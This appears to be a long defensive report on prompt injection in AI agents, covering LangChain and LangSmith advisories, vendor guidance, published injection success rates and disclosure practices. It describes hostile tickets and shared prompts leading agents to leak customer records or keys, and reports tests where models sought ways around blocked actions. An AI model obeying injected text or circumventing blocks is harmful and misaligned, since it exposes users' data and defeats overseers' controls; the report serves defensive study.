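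The same page labels the current default, `core`, as unsafe for untrusted input. It labels `messages`, which allows only chat messages, as safe. The December repair therefore replaced a dangerous default with a less dangerous one, and developers who handle untrusted data still have to read the manual and choose a stricter setting. The sample code on the page loads data with the default list and adds the comment "recommended", so a developer who copies it gets the setting that the text above it warns about.

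### Unsafe paths inside the framework

A changed default does not affect code that sets the option itself, and some of LangChain's own code did. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), published on 8 May, describes older parts of the framework that called `load()` with `allowed_objects="all"`, the broadest setting. These parts included a feature for remembering conversations and two for streaming output. The December advisory had already named all three as routes for the earlier flaw.

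To exploit this, an attacker had to send structured data, such as JSON, to an application that passed it to LangChain unchanged. The full advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026), includes an example entry that makes LangChain create an AI message containing the attacker's text. If the application stores this message in the conversation's history, the model will later treat it as its own earlier output. An attacker could also forge a system message, which normally carries the developer's instructions. Applications that reduced each request to plain text before passing it on were probably safe.

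The release also fixed a way around December's new marker, and the maintainers deprecated the three older features. The documentation had mostly pointed developers to newer alternatives, but without a deprecation notice, developers with working programs had little reason to switch. The maintainers also announced that future versions will require developers to say which objects `load()` may rebuild. That would remove the unsafe default, but every program that relies on it would have to change.

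An advisory for LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing and debugging agents, followed five days later. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) concerns prompts that people share publicly on the platform. A developer can load one into a program by giving its owner and name. Besides text, a prompt can contain settings for the model, including the address that receives the model's requests. A malicious prompt could therefore send an attacker the shop's customer records and the key that the shop uses to pay for its model. LangSmith's software had treated a stranger's prompt the same way as one from the developer's own company.

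LangSmith now loads public prompts only if the developer sets `dangerously_pull_public_prompt=True`. This is probably the best designed of LangChain's flags, because developers who use only their own company's prompts never need it and so don't get into the habit of setting it.

OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026) tells developers to set the flag only after reviewing the prompt's contents, and says that trusting the publisher's account is not enough. But the flag stays in the code after the review. If the publisher later changes the prompt, or an attacker takes over the account, a program that loads the latest version will accept the new contents without requiring another review.

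Prompts from the developer's own organization don't need the flag. An attacker who steals an employee's access key can replace one of these prompts, but the advisory makes the organization responsible for that risk and recommends reviewing prompts as carefully as code. Another option, `include_model`, lets a prompt create objects from other companies' model libraries. The advisory says this materially increases the risk with outside prompts, but the option's name doesn't indicate that.

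## What the large AI platforms document for developers

LangChain's flags and defaults control the software around a model. Whether the model follows hostile instructions in a ticket depends largely on the company that trained it, which has usually tested this at length. Model vendors share what they know through developer guides, their own agents' permission settings, and system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and risks.

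### OpenAI's guide for agent developers

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* accompanies Agent Builder, a tool for assembling an agent from connected steps. A copy from February 2026 opens with prompt injection. Its example is very close to the shop's: injected text gets a data lookup agent to send raw customer records instead of a summary. This is clearer than MCP's security principles or LangChain's policy because it names the attack and shows developers how it could harm them.

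The warning is less well placed. It is on a separate page from the code that developers copy, and in February that page was under the heading "Legacy APIs", where someone starting a new project has little reason to look. A developer might instead find OpenAI's more general *Safety best practices*, which first recommends a free moderation service to reduce unsafe content in a model's output. The service would probably not flag a polite email containing ten customers' addresses. The same page also advises developers to test their own product with attacks before release, which could reveal the problem if they think to try a hostile ticket.

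The best advice in OpenAI's agent guide is to keep untrusted text out of developer messages, which carry the application's own instructions and take precedence over what users write. If the shop pasted each ticket into its developer message, the attacker's instructions would carry the shop's authority. OpenAI recommends passing the text through a user message instead. This gives the text less authority, but a model normally still tries to do what a user message asks, so a malicious ticket could get it to email a customer list if the shop never prohibited that.

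Structured outputs are a stronger protection. The developer splits the agent into steps and lets only certain fields pass between them. In the shop, it could work like this:

1. A model with no tools reads the ticket. It can output only a problem type (`late`, `damaged`, `refund` or `other`) and an eight-digit order number.
2. Ordinary code rejects any other output and checks that the order belongs to the person who opened the ticket.
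3. A second model, which has the lookup and email tools, receives the two fields and never sees the ticket.

No field can carry the injected sentence to the second model. The attacker can still get the first model to choose the wrong problem type, but that does little harm. However, the second model also can't respond to anything specific in the complaint. Adding a free-text `summary` field would fix this, but it would again let an attacker pass instructions to the second model. OpenAI acknowledges that structured outputs and isolation "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove, this risk".

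OpenAI also recommends GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini in the guide because they resist injection better, but gives no figures. This advice is now outdated. OpenAI later built GPT-Red, an AI system that attacks other models, and tested it on GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5. GPT-Red found a successful injection in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A developer who follows the guide today would choose a model several generations old.

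### ChatGPT asks for approval less often than the guide recommends

OpenAI tells developers to keep approvals on for all MCP tools, so that end users can confirm every operation, "including reads and writes". At the shop, a member of staff would have to approve each ticket the agent opens, each lookup and each email. This would stop the attack if that person noticed the odd recipient. But in a chat where customers talk to the agent directly, the end user giving approval could be the attacker.

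OpenAI's March 2026 article on designing agents describes a more selective approach in ChatGPT. OpenAI looks for a *source*, a way for an attacker to influence the agent, combined with a *sink*, a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. For example, opening a web address is usually harmless, but it becomes a sink if the address contains private information from the conversation. A mechanism called Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send such information to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

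| | OpenAI's advice to developers, February 2026 | OpenAI's approach in ChatGPT, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When a person must approve | Before every MCP tool operation | When information from the conversation would go to a third party |
| Filters on incoming text | An "effective first wave of protection", though not foolproof | Fully developed attacks usually get past them |
| Control over data | Fixed fields between steps | Checks on outgoing data, and sandboxes for small apps that the agent creates |
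| Remaining risk | Agents "can still make mistakes or be tricked" | Some attacks may succeed, so the system must limit their effects |

The ChatGPT approach is better for most agents because people get few questions, and get them when something is at stake. But it's harder to build. Turning on approvals takes one setting, whereas the shop would have to write code that compares each outgoing email with the records the agent has read. That code might miss an address that the model has reworded or encoded. OpenAI has published a paper on how Safe Url works, which helps developers who have the time and skill to build their own version.

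OpenAI also gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. Unlike an approval step in code, the policy works only if the model follows it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, which made far fewer mistakes to begin with. Astra's rate of data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

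These tests measured misuse through the model's own errors, so they don't show how well the policy works against an attacker. OpenAI describes the policy as the default for users. The higher figures are probably more relevant to developers who build their own agent without a similar policy.

### Permission modes and what vendors call them

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, so its vendor usually offers several permission modes, which determine which actions the agent takes immediately and which ones wait for approval. In a cautious mode, the agent can read files but needs approval to edit one or run a command. A looser mode might allow edits inside the project but still require approval for commands, and the loosest mode requires no approval.

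Some vendors now put an automated reviewer between the agent and the user, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, and its Auto-review feature uses a second model to review certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If that model classifies a command as unsafe, Auto-review blocks it and sends the agent an instruction not to try anything similar.

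Vendors have chosen very different names for the option that turns the questions off. These were in use in 2025:

| Product | Option |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
| Codex (OpenAI) | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | `--yolo` |
| VS Code (Microsoft) | `chat.tools.autoApprove` |

The long Codex name is the most informative because it shows developers that the option removes two separate protections, approvals and the sandbox. Many people who want to skip approvals would be happy to keep the sandbox. But OpenAI undid much of this benefit by adding a short form, "yolo", that is easier to type. It stands for "you only live once", which suggests some recklessness but doesn't tell developers which protections they are removing. Microsoft's name describes only the convenience.

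None of the names indicates that the danger may come from someone else. A developer who sees "dangerously" may think of the agent deleting the wrong folder and decide that good backups make the risk acceptable. Backups don't help if the agent follows instructions in a stranger's README and sends out the developer's passwords.

Blocking an action also protects a developer only if the agent doesn't work around the block. OpenAI tested what its models do just after Auto-review blocks an action. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A second test used barriers in the working environment, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes situations without OpenAI's other safeguards.

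For the shop, this means a restriction has to cover every way the agent can reach the data. If the lookup tool blocks access to other customers' records but the agent also has a general database tool, the agent may use that instead, even if no attacker prompts it to.

### Published injection rates

Vendors publish attack success rates in their system cards, not in their developer guides or option names. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks the results down by type of environment, number of attempts and safeguards. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, and for GPT-6 Astra it also worked with Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking AI systems. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) covers a related model.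 Its score is the share of indirect attacks that failed, so 2.87% succeeded.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
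| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |

Where a result covers several attempts, the percentage is the chance that at least one of them works.

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment, but most attacks succeeded in the graphical interface environment. A single figure for a model can therefore mean little, and the coding result would badly mislead a developer whose agent operates a graphical interface.

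The two tests of OpenAI's models also show different amounts of progress. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate fell by a factor of 18 for GPT-Red's attacks and by a factor of about three for Gray Swan's. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra with GPT-Red's methods, so its training had already included the kind of attacker used in the GPT-Red test. The Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to an unfamiliar attacker, although those attacks date from the first months of 2026 and someone targeting Astra today would write new ones.

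Developers also need to know whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios, because the two call for very different designs. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 200 has roughly a 56% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, that chance is 0.41%.

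A model can resist injection well and still be less safe in other ways. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its September 2026 card. But of the models tested, it refused malicious requests from users least often. A shop worried about hostile tickets might reasonably choose it, while a company that opens a coding agent to the public would also have to consider its refusal rate.

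These figures go out of date quickly because each new model has its own card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out less than eleven weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection in agents. Mowshowitz reviewed that card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Developers who chose a model in September for its injection rate would already have to check the figures again.

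### Why a 1% rate is not a 1% risk

Suppose a hostile ticket has a 1% chance of hijacking the shop's agent. Tickets are free to send, so the attacker sends 100, each worded differently.

The shop is safe only if all 100 attempts fail. Each has a 99% chance of failing, so the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In general, with a success rate of *p* per attempt and *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

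| Attempts at 1% each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

The formula assumes that each ticket has the same chance of working, regardless of whether earlier ones worked. Real attacks differ from this in two ways.

Some agents are much easier to hijack than others, which a published average doesn't show. A rate of 1% could mean that 1% of attacks succeed against every agent, or that every attack succeeds against one agent in a hundred and none succeed against the rest. In the second case, repeating an attack on the same agent would gain the attacker nothing. The Opus 4.6 results suggest that real systems are somewhere in between. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would be 99% certain to succeed within 24 attempts, but 21.4% of attacks on the graphical interface had still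 not succeeded after 200. The same calculation also overestimates the risk for Claude Opus 4.7, where a 0.1% chance per attempt would give 9.5% after 100 attempts, and Anthropic reported 5 to 6%.

Attackers also learn. If the agent's replies reveal what it refused and why, the attacker can improve each ticket, so the chance of success rises with each attempt and the risk is higher than the formula predicts. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse it, perhaps against every shop with a similar agent.

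More reassuringly, the published rates apply only to hostile text, and most tickets a business receives are honest complaints about parcels. TechRepublic points out that the GPT-5.6 results are not the probability of a breach in production. To estimate that probability, a developer would need to know how many attacks to expect, which vendors can't tell them.

### What developers can do with the figures

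A shop that expects 100 hostile tickets a year might be choosing between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-Red's rates applied to its agent and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year would be about 95% with Sol and 19% with Astra. Even Astra's 19% is far too high if one success sends customers' addresses to a stranger, so the shop has to restrict the lookup tool whichever model it chooses. With that restriction, a hijacked agent can give the attacker only the attacker's own record, and the difference between the models hardly matters for this attack.

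The figures are more useful when the harm is small and can be measured in money. If the agent can give a customer $10 of store credit without approval, the shop should expect to lose about $29 over 100 hostile tickets with Sol and $2 with Astra. It can compare these losses with the cost of the better model or of having staff approve each credit. The attempts don't have to be independent for this calculation, because average losses add up either way. The estimate fails if an attacker finds a wording that works and sends it a thousand times, so the shop also needs a daily limit on credit.

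Developers can also reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. The shop could limit how many tickets a new account can open and alert staff when its code blocks a suspicious email. An attacker can get around the limit with more accounts, but the alert gives the shop a chance to notice the attack before it succeeds.

System cards would help developers more if vendors always gave results for each type of agent, over many attempts, and with only the safeguards available through the API. Anthropic's breakdown for Opus 4.6 came close to this. The developer guide would also be a better place for the figures than a system card, which can run to hundreds of pages and deals mostly with other subjects. In its guide, OpenAI asks developers to use "caution in what access you give agents", and a line about 8.5% of attacks succeeding within 15 attempts would give them a concrete reason to do so.

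## Known-issue lists, advisories and quiet fixes for coding agents

An injection rate measures how well a model resists injection attacks on average. Vendors also receive reports of attacks on specific products, and have to decide what to fix and whom to tell. Google warned users of its coding agent Antigravity at first launch and put the main risks on a public list. When a researcher found that outsiders could hijack code-review agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, all three companies paid a bounty and none published an advisory.

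### Antigravity's warnings and default settings

Google released Antigravity, a code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code, on 18 November 2025. Its agent can edit files, run commands and use a browser. According to PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, users see a warning about data exfiltration when they first open the editor.

A second warning appears when users open a project. Antigravity asks whether they trust the project's authors and says the agent may take "unsafe actions based on the files' content", which could leak or destroy data. The warning names a harm and appears when users have to decide, but *Forced Descent* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, points out that they have little choice. Users who decline in VS Code can still do most of their work, whereas Antigravity's agent never finishes loading unless they accept. Mindgard also considers the wording too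 narrow, because an attacker could do much more than leak or delete files.

The recommended settings worked against both of Google's warnings. Although Google told users that hostile text could mislead the agent, one setting let the agent decide when a person should review its plans, and another let it decide which commands to run without asking. PromptArmor's researchers accepted both settings by clicking "next". Antigravity also encourages people to run several agents in the background, and PromptArmor found it "extremely implausible" that users would review every action.

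Some protections had gaps that no warning mentioned. By default, the agent's file reader could not open files excluded from a project's shared code, which often contain passwords, but the agent could read them with a terminal command. The browser could visit only approved sites, but Google's default list included one where anyone can record the data sent to it. Antigravity also had no way to require approval for MCP tool calls, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, although under the MCP specification there SHOULD always be a human who can deny them.

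About a week after Antigravity launched, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described five weaknesses in it on his blog, Embrace The Red. He found that it had inherited several flaws he had reported in the code editor Windsurf in May 2025, before Google paid some $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's code.

### Google's list of known issues

Google's page of known issues for Antigravity has two entries, which Mindgard reproduces:

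| | Data theft | Command execution |
|---|---|---|
| What can happen | The agent follows instructions in source code or other content and leaks files from the user's computer | The agent follows such instructions and runs commands |
| Settings covered | All | Those that let the agent decide which commands to run, or that run nearly all of them automatically |
| What the entry leaves out | Antigravity's separate browser agent | The browser agent, and any attack that works with automatic commands turned off |

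Google writes with unusual frankness that the agent is cautious about opening sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement". According to Embrace The Red, Google began documenting the issues publicly after researchers started reporting them, and said it was working on fixes.

Google pays only for the first report of a vulnerability, so an attack that matches its known-issues list earns nothing. Adam Swanda describes an example in *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (deadbits, 2025). Swanda reported an attack on 19 November, and Google replied the next day that it was "Intended Behavior", with a link to the list's data-theft entry. That entry covered leaking data through images, whereas Swanda's attack got the agent to use its tools. Swanda could understand, though, if Google wanted to treat everything injected text can make an agent do as a single risk.

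Mindgard found that a malicious project could install a backdoor that ran whenever Google's Antigravity started, even after the user had removed and reinstalled the program. Google closed Mindgard's report as a known issue after two days, then reopened it when Mindgard objected. On 25 November, Google widened the data-theft entry in its known-issues list to cover "multiple vectors" and leaks "by other means", without telling Mindgard.

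The wider entry still didn't describe a backdoor. The command entry didn't fit either, because the attack worked with automatic commands turned off, and Google asks researchers on its page to report attacks that work that way. Mindgard also argues that the attack isn't prompt injection, since Antigravity is designed to obey the rules file inside a project. That argument is less convincing, because a stranger may have written the file. After Mindgard published its findings, Google sent the report to the product team but initially judged that the flaw wasn't severe enough for a reward.

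The disagreement is about what "known" means. Many attacks that start with injected text also depend on a separate mistake that programmers can correct, such as letting the agent overwrite a file that controls what runs at startup. If Google knows that injected text can mislead its agent, it in a sense knows about all of these attacks, but a known-issue entry about that general cause can hide the separate mistake from the people who would fix it.

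Google has accepted at least one report that involves injection. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026) reports that Google paid a bounty for a flaw that bypassed Antigravity's strictest security setting, and patched it in February 2026. Google seems to accept reports that a setting doesn't provide its stated protection, but to treat similar harm under the recommended settings as already known.

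The list has lasted longer than a temporary notice should. In March, *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (NDevTK, 2026) still quoted the list's request for reports about the "off" setting. In June, seven months after the launch, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) showed that injected text could still get Antigravity to leak a user's secrets.

### How much a public list helps

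A company deciding whether to allow Antigravity can learn from two short entries in the known-issue list that the agent may leak files or run an attacker's commands. Because the list is public, outsiders can also check it, which is how Mindgard was able to document the changes of 25 November.

But Google publishes the list on its Bug Hunters site, among its guidance on invalid reports, and few developers read bounty rules. The MCP project's list of intentional behaviors has the same limited audience.

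Even experts can misread such a list. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, describes the known issues as attacks "through the browser agent", but Google's page expressly excludes such attacks. PromptArmor's demonstration used the browser agent to send data out, yet PromptArmor skipped private disclosure on the grounds that Google already knew about the risk. Misreading a list can therefore discourage people from reporting problems that aren't on it.

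When a vendor rejects a report, it also removes the researcher's main reason to keep quiet. Swanda published five days after Google's reply, so attackers could read about the technique while users still had no fix. Rehberger also published the weaknesses but withheld the working attack text.

Google approved a data-recording site by default and released weaknesses that a researcher had reported in the same code six months earlier. It can reasonably say that nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, and that a company waiting for one would never release an agent. That justifies releasing a product that injected text can sometimes mislead, but it's a poor excuse for either of these problems. Rehberger called most of the repairs "relatively simple bug fixes". Google could also have recommended that users approve commands themselves, and left the riskier setting for people who looked for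 it.

### Code-review agents: three bounties and no advisories

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control", his findings with two Johns Hopkins University researchers on three agents that work on code stored on GitHub. Text from an outsider could hijack each agent and expose the access keys available to it. Guan had reported the problem to all three vendors, and each confirmed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

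The table combines SecurityWeek's account with The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*:

| Product | Bounty | Vendor's response | Advisory or CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | None |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt | None |
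| Copilot Agent (GitHub, owned by Microsoft) | $500 | Classified it as a known architectural limitation | None |

The Hacker News' *Google Patches Antigravity IDE Flaw* (2026) included the three among "now-patched" flaws, which overstates the fixes. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still had the same tools as before, so its safety depended on the model following the new instructions. Anthropic's agent still had more tools than a security review needs. Guan expected a reworded attack to still work against it, but hadn't attempted a full bypass.

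Anthropic raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 while handling the report, then paid a $100 bounty. LangChain paid $4,000 for a flaw rated 9.3. Bounties vary a lot between companies, but $100 is oddly low for a flaw that the vendor considers critical.

GitHub at first dismissed the report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce". As with Antigravity, the vendor's knowledge of the problem counted against the person who reported it and didn't help customers, who had not been told.

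Anthropic revised the "security considerations" in its documentation but sent no notice prompting existing users to reread them. Someone choosing the tool that winter could have read the revised version, but a team that had installed it the previous summer had little reason to go back. About five months passed between Anthropic's payment in November 2025 and Guan's publication.

### What a missing CVE means for a team on an old version

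Teams often pin the tools in their automated workflows to an exact version, which stays in use until someone changes it. This is good security practice. If an attacker takes over a tool's repository and releases a malicious version, a team that pinned an earlier one doesn't run it. But the team also doesn't receive fixes automatically, so it relies on someone telling it when to update.

Suppose the shop's programmers pinned a code-review agent in September, and its vendor quietly blocked a dangerous command in November. With a CVE, the shop would probably find out like this:

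1. The vendor publishes an advisory that gives the affected versions and a severity.
2. The shop's scanner compares its list of tools with a database of advisories and finds a match.
3. The scanner alerts the team, and the severity determines how soon the shop's own rules require a repair.
4. Someone updates the tool, replaces any keys that the agent could reach and checks the logs for signs of theft.

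Without the CVE or an advisory, the scanner finds no match and reports nothing, which looks the same as a clean result. The team may still learn that a newer version exists, but nothing marks the update as urgent. Whoever eventually installs it won't know to replace the keys, so any keys an attacker copied in October will still work.

The gap also affects people outside the team. A customer's auditor who asks about open vulnerabilities will get an honest answer that omits this one. Many organizations decide what to fix first by following a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. A flaw needs a CVE to be included in that catalog.

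The repairs were partial, so an advisory would have helped even teams on the latest version. It could have recommended giving the agent fewer tools and keeping valuable keys out of its reach. Willison similarly advises that any credentials coding agents can see should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. Teams can follow that advice without waiting for a new version, but someone has to tell them they need to.

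### Why vendors hesitate

The Next Web describes prompt injection as a "grey zone", closer to model behavior than to a bug in the code. If hostile text can mislead every agent, issuing a CVE for each successful wording would produce an endless list that security teams would soon ignore.

This is a good argument against assigning a CVE to every injection, but it doesn't rule out CVEs for attacks that involve injection. Windsurf and Anthropic's Git server have CVEs for flaws that attackers would exploit through injected text. Their developers could fix these flaws without solving prompt injection. Claude Code Security Review also qualifies for a CVE by that standard, since Anthropic found a command to block and Guan found other tools to remove.

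Vendors also point out, with some justification, that hosted services update automatically. Of the three code-review products, this applies best to Copilot Agent, which GitHub runs, and less well to the other two, because customers set the version in their own workflows. Even with a hosted service, customers may need to replace keys or check their logs after the vendor fixes its side.

Partial mitigations are hard to describe in an advisory, which usually names the version that fixes the problem. If attackers can probably bypass the new version's mitigation too, the vendor has to either call that version a fix, which is misleading, or mark every version as affected. If it marks every version, scanners keep raising an alert that nobody can clear, and customers keep asking when a fix will come.

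Vendors and researchers already publish CVEs for flaws without a complete fix. Several of the products in OX Security's advisory, for example, had a CVE before they had any patch. In an advisory, they can state that all versions are affected and that the new one blocks the attack as reported, then list what customers should restrict. LangChain does something similar in its advisories, explaining which inputs remain unsafe after an update.

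### Microsoft's CVE for a hosted assistant

These difficulties don't rule out a CVE. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. Researchers at Aim Security had found that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by emailing an employee hidden instructions. Copilot could read the email when the employee later asked a related question, and the employee didn't have to click anything.

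This was indirect prompt injection in a hosted service. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had no update to install. It still gave the flaw a CVE with a severity score of 9.3 and said no customers had been affected. It didn't claim to have made the model immune to injected text.

A scanner can't do much with such a CVE, because there is no installed version to compare. But a security team can find the record, ask what the assistant could read, and consider the answer when deciding how much access to give it. Microsoft had announced in 2024 that it would publish CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, chose differently for Copilot Agent less than a year after the email case, so whether an injection flaw gets a CVE can depend on which part of a company receives the report.

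### What the EU now requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes part of this decision away from vendors. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They have to send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation;
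- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available.

They must also inform affected users and tell them about any steps they can take to protect themselves. The Act has similar reporting rules for severe security incidents.

The Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, if the manufacturer supplies it commercially in the EU. The manufacturer can be based anywhere, and the reporting duty includes products that were already on the market. The Act appears to cover downloadable editors such as Antigravity. It generally doesn't cover services that run entirely on the vendor's servers, unless a covered product needs them to work. The servers behind Antigravity's agent would therefore probably count, but an assistant used only through a website might not. Open-source software that nobody supplies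 commercially is outside the Act, and foundations that support commercially used open-source projects have lighter duties.

The reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration isn't enough. Guan's report alone wouldn't have obliged Anthropic, Google or GitHub to tell anyone, even if the rule had been in force a year earlier. Reports to the authorities aren't public, so developers who aren't among the affected users may never hear of the flaw.

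Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Once manufacturers have released a security update, they will have to publish a description of the vulnerability it fixes, the products affected, the severity and what users should do. That should end many quiet fixes. However, the duty applies only after an update, so a vendor that calls a problem an architectural limitation and changes nothing may not have to publish anything.

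From the same date, new products will need a secure default configuration, unless they are made to order for a business customer that agrees otherwise. Manufacturers will also have to release new products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, which will be difficult for any product with a public list of ways to steal its users' files.

Regulators will probably look more closely at what the vendor could have controlled, including the settings it recommends, because no vendor could sell an agent in Europe if every susceptibility to injected text counted as such a vulnerability. Google could then still sell an agent that hostile text sometimes misleads, but it would struggle to defend a default that lets the agent decide which commands need approval.

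## Experiments on whether warnings change what developers do

Researchers have tested whether developers act on lists, advisories and warnings, mostly by giving programmers a small task in which it is easy to make a security mistake and then checking their code. The tasks involve encryption and password storage, not prompt injection, so AI tool vendors need some care in applying the results.

### A warning that appears when the code runs

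In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) modified PyCrypto, a popular encryption library for the programming language Python, to print a warning with security advice whenever a program used one of several weak options. PyCrypto offers both strong and weak ciphers (methods of scrambling data) and normally gives no warning when a program uses a weak one.

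The warning about the old cipher RC4 showed the problem in red, gave the file and line, and included a notice that other people might be able to read the data. It then gave a replacement line of code that used the strong cipher AES, and instructions for turning the warning off.

The researchers recruited most participants by emailing contributors to Python projects on GitHub. The emails did not mention security. Each participant wrote code for an imaginary app whose users collect sensitive measurements in dangerous places. The two tasks were to encrypt some text and to create an encryption key and store it safely. The researchers randomly gave each participant either the ordinary library or the changed one, and 53 participants gave usable results.

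The warning appeared in 11 cases, and in 8 of them (73%) the participant then submitted a secure solution. With the ordinary library, 22 solutions had a mistake that would have triggered the warning, and participants corrected only one. Across both tasks, 50.7% of solutions were secure with the changed library and 26.9% with the ordinary one.

This is good evidence that a timely warning can work, but the 73% success rate comes from just 11 cases (8 out of 11). Another five people quit after seeing a warning, and if all five would have left their code insecure, the rate falls to 8 out of 16. The participants were unpaid volunteers with an average of almost 16 years' experience, so they probably cared more about code quality than most people working to a deadline.

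The warning appeared in only half of the insecure cases in its group, because the researchers hadn't written warnings for every error. For example, some participants used a type of encryption that the changes didn't cover.

Some of the warned participants struggled with the advice. In three cases they used the suggested code unchanged, and in five they chose a different secure setting, at least twice because they seemed unable to get the suggestion working. But on the encryption task, everyone who saw the warning, whether or not they followed it, judged correctly whether their final code was secure, compared with 66% of comparable cases in the other group.

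In a follow-up, Gorski, Acar and colleagues (2020), in *Listen to Developers!*, asked 25 professional developers in focus groups what they wanted from such warnings. For messages in the console (the text window where a program prints its output), they suggested five core elements:

- a classification of the message, so that developers can tell what kind it is;
- a title;
- the location in the code;
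- a link to detailed information;
- color.

Replacement code isn't among the five, although the 2018 warning included it. The focus groups show what developers find helpful, which may differ from what gets them to change their code.

### Libraries that leave fewer choices

A library's designers can also remove the weak options, which leaves less to warn about. Acar, Backes and colleagues tested this in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), which Gorski's team later used as a model. They assigned Python developers to one of five encryption libraries and analyzed the work of 256 of them. With PyCrypto and M2Crypto, developers must choose ciphers and settings. The designers of cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl aimed for ease of use and made many of those choices themselves.

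The table compares each library with PyCrypto on the simpler tasks, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. The figures are odds ratios, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A star marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Library | Odds that the code worked | Odds that working code was secure |
|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | 0.26 | 2.2* |
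| cryptography.io | 1.7* | 19 |
| Keyczar | 0.10 | 25 |
| PyNaCl | 1.6* | 11 |

Developers who had fewer choices to make wrote much safer code when they got it to work, but most Keyczar users didn't get that far. They produced only 23 working solutions across all tasks, 18 of them secure. One left a comment in ASCII art: "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." If a vendor's safe library is unusable, developers may go back to the unsafe one.

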